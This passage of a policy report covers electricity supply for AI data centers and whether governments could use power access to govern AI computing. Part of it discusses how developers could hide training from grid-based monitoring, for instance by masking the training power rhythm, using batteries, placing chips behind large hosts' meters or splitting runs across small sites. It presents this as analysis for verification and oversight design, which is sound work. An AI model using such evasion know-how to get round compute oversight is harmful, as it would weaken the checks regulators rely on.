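Other developers have chosen states whose permitting rules suit them. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center just across the border in Mississippi, where it could run turbines for up to 12 months as "temporary" equipment without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines at the plant, totaling 1.2 GW.

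Of these needs, equipment affects factories most directly. Data center developers compete with utilities for large turbines, and the first free manufacturing slots are now after 2030. One buyer paid 16% above the factory price to take over another's earlier slot, or 46% above it once all costs were included. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that transformers linking power plants to high-voltage lines take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A utility that loses a turbine to a data center may have to delay a power plant that would have served a steel mill.

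The move toward engines and fuel cells eases this conflict because utilities buy few of them. Manufacturers are also expanding. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. But engines still need transformers, switchgear and electricians, and so do factories and the data centers themselves.

### Why AI companies can pay

SemiAnalysis found that on-site power often costs much more than grid power. A rough estimate is $125 per MWh before maintenance. A plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion, and at 82% average use, the rate Dominion reported for large data centers, those computers consume 7.2 TWh a year. Repaying the $5 billion over 15 years at 10% interest therefore costs about $90 per MWh. Gas adds $33, assuming a price of $4 per thousand cubic feet and the roughly 8.3 thousand cubic feet per MWh implied by the Nexus Hubbard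 contract. With a 20-year loan at 8%, the total would be about $105 per MWh.

A smelter that paid $125 per MWh would spend $1,750 on electricity for each tonne of aluminum, 56% of the London price Century expects. Even if the smelter got the power plant for free, the gas alone would cost most of the $40 per MWh it can afford. A combined-cycle plant would burn less gas, but the smelter would wait much longer for it.

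AI companies earn far more from each MWh than smelters do. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or nearly $14,000 per MWh. A smelter earns about $225 per MWh. Few data centers are likely to do as well as that estimate, and three months earlier Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Anthropic's figure only in the tens of billions per gigawatt. But even at $20 billion per gigawatt, power at $125 per MWh would take less than 5% of revenue, and a one-year delay would cost four times as much as the power plant.

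AI companies have also relaxed their reliability standards, which makes on-site power cheaper because a plant needs fewer spare units. Many of Meta's AI data centers are designed for only 99% availability and have no backup generators. That permits about 88 hours of outages a year, ten times the legal limit for critical military missions.

Most data centers with their own power plants plan to rely on them only until the utility connects them, then keep them as backup. While they wait, they remain in the connection queue and may hold reserved capacity that a factory could use. Some projects are exceptions, such as a Meta campus in Ohio designed never to connect to PJM's grid.

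A data center can also take over an existing power plant, which adds nothing to supply. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. ERCOT can order the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, which protects other customers in an emergency. The rest of the time, most of the plant's output can go to the data center.

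### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" generation for their data centers and to pay for the power delivery infrastructure those sites need, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The generation must be "new or otherwise additive," the American Public Power Association reports. A company might argue that "otherwise additive" includes an old plant kept from closing.

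The pledge is not legally binding. At the signing, one official said the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). In *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, the law firm Perkins Coie describes the approach as a voluntary industry commitment in place of new statutory mandates. More than 200 companies had signed by late July (Moon, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*, 2026).

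One of them was the utility Duke Energy, which promised that households and small businesses would not pay for the growth in data centers. North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to turn the promise into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). More states are creating such protections through the rates they set for large users.

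Congress has considered a legal requirement. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill unlikely to pass the Senate before the November elections and expected it mainly to reinforce what states were already doing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argues that the rule should cover every user of 100 MW or more, not only data centers. A smelter would owe upgrade costs too, as it would under FERC's proposals, while a 20 MW arms factory would be exempt either way.

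Neither the pledge nor the bill gives factories priority for power. A company can fulfill the pledge and still outbid a utility for a turbine.

### Cutting demand for a few hours

Grids have enough power plants to cover a few extreme hours, so much of their capacity is idle for the rest of the year. A data center that avoids drawing grid power in those hours can use the idle capacity the rest of the time. During the extreme hours, it can run on its own generators or batteries, send work to a data center in another region, or compute less. Training an AI model can usually pause and resume from a saved copy, but a user waiting for an answer needs a computer somewhere to keep working.

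Suppose a region's demand peaks at 100 GW but exceeds 95 GW in only 40 hours a year. A new 5 GW data center running constantly would raise the peak to 105 GW. If it cuts its use by half on average during those 40 hours, timing the cuts to keep total demand within 100 GW, it loses 100 GWh of the 43,800 GWh it could have used in a year, or about 0.23%.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, estimates how much new demand existing capacity could serve if that demand made brief cuts, which it calls "curtailment-enabled headroom." The study covers the 22 largest American grid areas, which have 95% of the country's load. According to Utility Dive, these areas could take 76 GW if new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly use, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. The average cut would last about two hours (Data Center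 Dynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*).

The lower figure is about 10% of national peak demand and most of the 90 GW that utilities expect data centers to add by 2030. But the Duke researchers describe it as a first-order estimate and call for more precise analysis of each grid area. A regional total does not show whether a particular substation has room, and developers do not spread their projects to match the available headroom.

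Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate much less spare capacity. They count only capacity that a grid operator can rely on after setting aside reserves, and expect the country to have none to spare by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027/2028 already left its region about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. The two findings are compatible, because a data center that reliably stops drawing grid power at peak demand needs little of that capacity. The operator still has to decide whether it can trust the data center to do so. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to be the more common solution, partly because it lets developers control the schedule.

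Large users have also had weak incentives to cut demand. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that markets can pay power plants to reduce output during a surplus, but that no framework rewards large users for using less in a shortage. Regulators have begun to change this. Song and colleagues compared nine grid operators and found interruptible or limited connections in use at six, including those of Texas, Ireland and Britain, and under discussion at the other three.

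In a field trial in Phoenix in May 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during a peak in local demand, while keeping the AI jobs within agreed performance limits. The trial shows that software can make such cuts on command, but the chips drew less than a megawatt, and a grid operator might need a much larger percentage cut in an emergency.

Flexible data centers could help factories connect to the grid. In the Ohio example, the steel mill and the data center each need 300 MW from a line with room for only one. If the line is full for only a few dozen hours a year, both could connect as long as the data center cuts its grid use in those hours. The mill would not need special priority.

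Computing can also move permanently. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, modeled data center locations worldwide and found that 10 to 15% of data centers would still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if developers kept building in the usual places. Building new sites where energy is plentiful and sending the work over fiber-optic cables could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. The best locations in the model are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. The model optimizes for costs and physical limits, but Norway and Denmark have since shown that governments may not want to host the additional data centers.

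### Is power the main limit on AI growth?

One view is that electricity supply limits how fast data centers can grow. CSIS argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that Washington should organize its near-term permitting and emergency powers around how quickly a site can get power for its chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 GW of new American data center demand in 2026, while the grid adds barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all users. They also report that utilities promise power for 2027 and then delay it to 2029.

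Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Such fast growth would be unlikely if power were a firm limit, although the capacity of the largest site doesn't show how many others are waiting for power. The rapid spread of on-site power plants in 2026 also supports Epoch AI's view, since these plants let developers avoid the wait for a grid connection at a price they could easily afford.

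The evidence favors the second view for the richest AI companies, at least over the next few years. They have bought engines, fuel cells and earlier turbine slots. Money has helped them much less with permits and pipelines, as Project Jupiter shows. Smaller developers may not be able to raise $5 billion per gigawatt. Economist Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, blames local bottlenecks from fast construction more than an overall shortage of electricity.

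If AI companies can't get more power at any price, they will want every megawatt a factory might use, and only priority rules or subsidies can protect the factory. If they can get more by paying for it, the biggest companies can supply their own power and leave the grid queue, which would push up the prices of gas, turbines and transformers. So far they have only partly left the queue. Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new data centers by 2030, about 36% of the total, which leaves about 40 GW for the grid.

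A small weapons factory could also build its own power plant. Five engines of 4.25 MW each would cover a 20 MW titanium furnace, and a sixth would be a spare. At the same emission rate, they would produce about 19 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far below the 250-ton limit. At $125 per MWh and 82% use, the electricity would cost about $18 million a year, which a defense ministry could afford if it needed the metal. The factory could be running in about two years if it can get the engines, a gas supply and a transformer before a data center buys them.

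## Could access to electricity be used to govern AI computing?

The grid operators and governments described so far rank electricity users to protect the grid, household bills, industry or defense. A government could also use its control over electricity to influence AI, for example by refusing power to a company that trains very capable models without safety tests. Researchers have mostly studied how to do this by controlling chips, and their criteria can also be used to judge whether controlling electricity would work.

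### Why governments might control computing power

Compute governance means steering AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. The best-known case for it comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute" for short. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can call the copies back. Compute comes from physical machines, which governments may be able to control because of four properties:

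- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power equipment.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy for one user is not free for another.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed.
- It has few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

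Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. They also warn that careless controls could invade privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

### How electricity compares

Large data centers are detectable partly because of the electricity they need. A 100 MW site needs a substation, and if it uses the grid, its developer must apply to the utility, sometimes years before the building opens. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023. But smelters and chip factories also draw that much power, so a large load isn't proof of AI.

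Electricity is excludable too, since a utility can refuse or disconnect a customer. But that customer may be able to generate its own power, while a company refused AI chips cannot make them.

Electricity is easy to measure. The best meters are accurate to 0.1%, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Estimating computing from electricity use is harder, because the amount of computing per megawatt depends on the chips.

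The biggest difference between electricity and AI chips is the number of suppliers. Parshall counts roughly 12,000 to 15,000 American power plants of at least 1 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce AI agreements, reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A developer usually deals with a single utility at each site, which gives that utility a lot of bargaining power there, but the developer can choose from thousands of sites.

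| Property | AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters are; a few chips are easy to hide | Large sites are; small ones look like ordinary businesses |
| Excludable | Whoever holds the chip controls access | A utility can refuse or disconnect, but the user may generate its own power |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips of known speed | Meters are accurate, but each megawatt supports more computing every year |
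| Few suppliers | One or a few companies at several steps | Thousands of power plants, though usually one utility per site |

### The claim that energy is a "key lever"

Some researchers argue that governments should treat energy as a separate control point for AI. In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) list energy as one of AI's five essential components, along with people and organizations, algorithms, data and compute. They call energy supply "a key lever for policymakers" because governments can approve, restrict or change energy projects, and they expect this authority to matter more as electricity becomes scarce. They reviewed AI laws in mid-2024 and found that neither the European Union nor China regulated AI's energy use.

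Gao and colleagues do not explain how a government would use access to electricity to govern AI computing or how companies might get around such control. Their claim also depends on electricity being scarce, and the richest AI companies have shown that they can pay to avoid much of that scarcity.

A government could influence AI companies much more by limiting their access to electricity than by raising its price. IFP's *Special compute zones* points out that the chips in an AI data center cost far more than the electricity they use. A tax of $50 per MWh would cost a site with 1 GW of computers about $360 million a year, or 1.8% of its revenue if it earned $20 billion. A year's delay in connecting the site to the grid would cost it all of that revenue.

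Access to electricity should become more valuable as AI data centers grow. In 2025, Anthropic expected that training leading models would require data centers with 5 GW of capacity in 2028. Few places could quickly supply that much power to one site.

### Signal, threshold and allocation

A government could use electricity in three ways:

- **As a signal.** Officials could use meter readings, permits and satellite images to find large computing sites. No one would lose power.
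- **As a threshold.** Legal duties could begin at a certain size. Every data center above 100 MW might have to report its chips and its largest training runs, for example.
- **As an allocation tool.** A utility could connect a site only if the owner accepted certain conditions, such as security standards or outside tests of its models. The government could also refuse a connection altogether.

Officials need more certainty to refuse a grid connection than to order an inspection. Misreading a signal might waste an inspection on a cold-storage warehouse, but wrongly refusing a connection could cost a company billions of dollars. Denmark's new queue rules already allocate power by type of customer, though not out of concern about what AI might do.

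### How much computing does a megawatt buy?

AI laws tend to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. To use megawatts as a threshold, a regulator would have to convert power into operations:

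operations = (site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per chip) × chip speed × utilization × time

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. It is about 1.1 to 1.2 at large data centers (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Plateau That Never Comes*). Power per chip includes the chip's share of the server around it. Utilization is a chip's actual speed as a percentage of its top speed.

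Take a 100 MW site with an overhead ratio of 1.2. Each chip needs 1.4 kW, can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 35% utilization for 90 days:

1. The computers receive 100 MW ÷ 1.2, or 83.3 MW.
2. That is enough for 83.3 MW ÷ 1.4 kW, or about 59,500 chips.
3. At 35% of their top speed, the chips do about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

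That is about eight times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 model, roughly 2 × 10²⁵, in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

These values fit Nvidia's H100, an older chip. Researchers compare newer chips by the power they need to match one H100. Parshall puts this at about 0.66 kW for Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers. With that value, the same 83.3 MW supports the equivalent of about 126,000 H100s, and the total doubles to 3.4 × 10²⁶. Training with less precise, 8-bit numbers could double it again, since an H100 does about twice as many of those operations each second.

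The formula can also run backward, to give the power needed to reach a legal limit in 90 days:

| Rule or proposal | Operations | Power with H100 values | Power with GB200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 0.6 MW | 0.3 MW |
| EU AI Act, safety evaluations | 10²⁵ | 6 MW | 3 MW |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 62 MW | 29 MW |
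| Bans proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 620 MW | 290 MW |

A 100 MW threshold would miss a site that could reach California's limit in three months, as well as a 15 MW site with H100s that could reach it in a year. Power thresholds are better suited to limiting computing speed than total computation. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, proposes banning computing systems faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. A system at that speed would need about 168 MW based on H100 figures, or 79 MW with GB200 servers.

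A threshold fixed in megawatts goes out of date quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. To keep covering the same amount of computing, a 100 MW threshold would have to fall to about 62 MW after one year, 39 MW after two and 24 MW after three. A rough check is Epoch AI's forecast that a 1 GW campus will support a run of about 10²⁸ operations by 2030. That is about six times what the formula gives for 1 GW with H100 values, and chips improving 1.6 times a year would make that gain in about four years.

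Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model. Parshall estimates that this number falls by a factor of about three each year. If both trends held, the power needed to train a model of a given ability in a given time would fall by a factor of almost five each year, from 100 MW to 21 MW after one year and about 4 MW after two. The threshold would therefore miss more sites that could train a dangerous model, while industry growth would push more sites that pose little danger above 100 MW.

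A regulator could revise the threshold every year, as tax authorities do with income bands. It could also set the limit in operations or chips and use megawatts only to decide which sites' operators must answer questions about their computing.

### How small a site can power data reveal?

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their cooling equipment. A building of 2,000 square meters can hold that many chips, but it needs a row of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have even one. By contrast, a 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW installation fits in a 12-meter container.

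The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every one above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Still, reaching the EU's 10²⁵ limit over 90 days takes less than 10 MW, so satellites alone could not enforce it.

Parshall looks at much smaller sites. The MIRI draft treaty would let people own up to 16 H100s without registering them, so an evader might spread a training run over many groups of that size. Each group would draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American households, which is too much to hide in a home. A group in a commercial building with its own meter would also stand out, because it would run day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six had demand that steady.

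Utilities already find hidden loads this small. Around 2010, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year at up to 4,000 sites, or about 24 kW per site. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80%. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the method detects only unmetered electricity, so it would miss an evader who paid the bill.

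An evader could also put the chips behind the meter of a large factory or hospital. Parshall assumes the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip group. Inspectors would have to visit these sites at random.

A run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 130 groups, so a random visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 5,400 visits over the two years, or 2,700 a year, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

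Smaller runs are harder to catch. At 10²⁵ operations, the evader would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year, or about 40,000 if the evader hid the groups in the largest hosts. These estimates assume that inspectors always recognize hidden chips. If they missed half of them, they would need twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the meter data. That is reasonable within one country, but a government hiding its own AI project could falsify the records.

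### Meters do not show what the computing is for

Power records alone aren't enough to distinguish an AI data center from other steady loads, such as cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the federal government identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. Even a confirmed AI site might be used to answer users' questions rather than to train a new model.

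A meter that takes more frequent readings could distinguish AI training from answering users' requests. In training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so answering them produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the training rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

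The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated their method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

Ordinary billing meters would be too slow for this method, which needs at least two readings a second. Most smart meters record electricity use only every 15 minutes or every hour. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger a false detection. Batteries are a larger problem because enough storage would flatten a site's demand completely and erase the rhythm, a case Kimpson and colleagues did not model. Operators with nothing to hide may also install batteries to protect their equipment, as xAI did in Memphis.

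Even a perfect electricity meter would show only that someone was training a model, not which model or whether it was dangerous. To find out, a regulator would have to ask the operator and check the answer against chip counts, logs or an inspection.

### Developers could split training among sites

AI training used to need all its chips in one place because they had to exchange results constantly. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and shares updates only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the computers that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronized once every 38 minutes.

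Large companies have a legitimate reason to split training across sites, because there may be no single place with enough power. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. Every site in such a run would still be visible to satellites and utilities. A rule could fail only if it treated each site separately, so it would need to count together all the sites that one company uses for the same model.

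Splitting a training run across hundreds of tiny sites is a greater threat, because no site would be large enough to notice. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modeled an evader with two years, a 100-megabit internet connection and the equivalent of at most 16 H100s at each site. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10²⁴ operations, about $31 million for 10²⁵ (34 sites) and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ (4,706 sites).

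The evader would also get a worse model. Small sites have little memory, so the model has to be small for the amount of training it gets. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data center. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator to assume a connection ten times faster and changed one of the penalties for splitting up the training. With the same 16-chip limit, he found that 298 sites would be enough for 10²⁶ operations.

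Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, tracing purchases and requiring registration of smaller clusters. Hidden sites also need staff. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip group would need about one hands-on repair a year, so a network of 130 groups would need at least one or two full-time technicians, as well as electricians and building staff who might reveal the sites.

Some skeptics think these measures cannot work for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Milton Mueller's argument that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such computing. It also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. For now, splitting the largest runs across many tiny sites is slow and expensive, so tracking electricity use remains a useful way to monitor frontier companies.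 It will be much less useful against anyone trying to reproduce last year's best model.

### On-site power and sites abroad

If Enverus's forecast for on-site power is right, a rule that applied only to grid connections would miss more than a third of new American data center capacity by 2030. The government could extend the rule to power plants, or attach conditions to the pipeline approvals and air permits that large gas plants usually need.

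Industrial sites that generate their own power leave records too. Parshall argues that if a refinery diverted 32 MW to hidden chips, the change would show up in its electricity exports, monthly generation reports, production figures or emissions. A government could hide its own project more easily. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

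Developers could also move training to another country, since a training run doesn't have to be near its users. Power Shift Chronicles' *Nowhere to hide*, a commentary, argues that American companies are already hedging in places with subsidized power, easy grid connections and governments willing to accept the extra load in return for access to AI. No utility can refuse power to a site outside its own territory, so a country acting alone has limited control over AI computing through electricity. Chip export rules reach further because they also apply when a company moves its chips abroad. Strict power conditions would work better if the main alternative locations adopted them too.

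### Who would make the decision?

Grid regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to judge an AI model. If a utility had to decide whether a training run was safe, it would either approve every run or refuse any that was unfamiliar.

An AI safety agency could make that judgment by examining the developer and issuing a certificate, and the utility would only check that the certificate existed before switching on the power. Norway's section 3-8 divides the work in a similar way between the cabinet and the grid companies. In the United States, this would probably require a new federal or state law.

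Under this arrangement, officials could delay a certificate to punish a political opponent or protect a favored company. Cutting off a site's power could also interrupt work unrelated to AI, since most data centers run a mixture of programs. Sastry and colleagues recommend using computing controls in advance only where the danger justifies them, with substantive and procedural safeguards. For electricity, those safeguards could include published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

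### Existing sites keep their power

A condition on new connections would not reach data centers that are already connected. Norway's section 3-8 and FERC's order to PJM similarly protect existing users. The first companies to build would keep their power without accepting the conditions that later ones would have to meet.

Existing sites can also add computing without asking for more power. If performance per watt increases 1.6-fold each year, a site that keeps replacing its chips can double its computing in about 18 months on the same connection. A regulator that reviewed a data center only when it applied for power would miss this growth.

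Conditions on continuing service would be more effective. For example, the operator of a large site might have to report its chips every year or report any major upgrade. Cutting off an existing site would be much harder to justify. In the United States, an alarming AI model probably would not justify an emergency order under section 202(c), because in peacetime the emergency has to concern the power supply.

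### Power or chips?

Restricting chips would be more effective than restricting electricity. A government that controls what TSMC and a few other companies ship can limit how much new computing any buyer, however small, can get. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored site would remain workable even if dangerous models came to need less computing.

Tracking new chips would not find those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips and that public data link about 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. A million H100s would need more than a gigawatt, so running them all in one place would draw attention, but their owners could spread them across many smaller sites.

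Electricity is most useful for finding data centers. It can help locate chips that have no built-in tracking and reveal a planned site years before the computers arrive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining several kinds of evidence, including suppliers' records, satellite images and inspections. It also proposes that inspectors compare a data center's design with the finished building, as nuclear inspectors do, to look for hidden rooms.

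Inspectors can also check power and chip records against each other. If an operator declares 30,000 H100s, the chips should draw about 50 MW at most, based on the same values as before. If the meter shows 70 MW, an inspector has reason to ask about the other 20 MW, which could run about 12,000 more H100s.

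## Have governments already used power or permits to steer AI?

No government appears to have made a data center's electricity supply depend on the safety of the AI models trained there. Several have used electricity prices, efficiency standards or location rules to influence who runs large computing sites, where they are and which chips they use. China has gone furthest, mainly to replace American chips with its own. In the United States, two members of Congress have proposed halting data center construction until AI safety laws are in place. Norway has used its data center rules to find out who the centers' customers are.

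### Half-price power for Chinese chips

In September 2025 the Chinese government banned certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then had to rely more on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers, most of which use more electricity for the same work. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that several companies complained to regulators about the cost. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centers, responded with subsidies that cut large sites' power bills by up to half. Sites that use foreign chips, including Nvidia's, do not qualify.

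The report that China offers half-price power only for Chinese chips comes from the *Financial Times*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips*. Chinese official sources support parts of it. Inner Mongolia government's computing policy, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), promises data centers a steady supply of cheap power. The city of Jiujiang rewards computing companies for their electricity use, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). In Chongqing, Yuzhong District government's *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025) offers up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to computing projects that use domestic technology and have won national recognition. The best evidence that the half-price power is only for Chinese chips is still the newspaper's unnamed sources.

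The size of the discount fits its reported purpose. Wccftech reports that the *Financial Times* described Chinese chips as 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with American export limits. If that means 30% to 50% less computing per unit of electricity, a Chinese chip needs 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Halving the electricity price would offset the cost of the extra power even at the top of that range.

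The subsidy alone probably would not persuade a company to change suppliers. A chip that draws 1.7 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 12 MWh a year at 82% of full load. At $60 per MWh, halving the price of power would save about $360 a year, while the hardware costs thousands of dollars. The discount looks more like compensation for the September ban.

Other Chinese rules put more direct pressure on chip buyers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips* reports that most Chinese data centers receive some state money, and that AI projects have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021. Developers halted some projects before construction, including one in the northwest that had planned to use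 Nvidia chips. According to PC Gamer, a data center adviser told the *South China Morning Post* that data centers nationwide were now required to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers.

eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero, by the company's own figures. American export controls, Chinese bans and purchasing rules all contributed, so nobody can say how much cheap power added, though it was probably not much.

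Cheap power has probably not increased China's total computing much so far either. The research firm Trivium China (2025) argues that cheap power lets Huawei make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but that chip supply still limits how fast China can build. If Chinese factories sell every AI chip they can make, a subsidy for running those chips changes who pays for the electricity but not the number of chips.

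### An efficiency standard that Nvidia's chip failed

Six months before the ban, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had advised companies to use energy-efficient chips in new and expanded data centers. Nvidia's H20 chip did not meet the standard, according to documents the *Financial Times* reviewed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) reports that strict enforcement would have kept Chinese companies from buying the chip and threatened Nvidia's $17 billion in Chinese revenue. Regulators had also privately urged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent not to buy it. Quartz reports that Nvidia sought a meeting with the agency's chairman and adjusted the chip to meet the rules.

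The standard is hard to explain as a way to save energy. If most Chinese chips are less efficient than the H20, a standard that excludes the H20 should exclude them too. Either the agency measured efficiency in a way that favored Chinese chips, or officials did not intend to apply the standard evenly. Half-price electricity for the less efficient chips is also an odd choice if the goal is to save energy.

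The standard's effect is unclear. It was guidance, and Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* describes the agency as "advising" companies. The government banned chips outright in September, which suggests that the guidance had not changed purchases enough. But an efficiency rule had a diplomatic advantage because a government can defend it as environmental policy.

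### Moving China's data centers

China also uses power and land rules to decide where computing takes place. A national program called "East Data, West Computing" sends work that can wait, such as storage backup and offline analysis, to central and western provinces. Services that need a quick response stay in the east, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*.

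Inner Mongolia's 2024 policy says any new data center equivalent to 3,000 standard racks or more should, in principle, be in the Horinger cluster near the city of Hohhot. A developer that builds elsewhere loses the support the policy offers. The province also offers an allocation of new wind and solar capacity to AI computing centers that cost at least 10 billion yuan and have more than 10,000 petaflops of capacity, roughly the top speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, once they are running. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot has since reached 125,000 petaflops, 96% of it for AI. The city also has other subsidies, including 50 million yuan a year in vouchers for buying computing time, and national policy favors the region, so the growth is weak evidence that any single measure worked.

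China also limits foreign investment in data centers to pilot areas in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, and investors elsewhere must follow restrictive joint venture rules, according to Uptime Institute (2025), which sets standards for data centers. None of the pilot areas is in the three provinces with the reported half-price power.

### The American bill to halt construction

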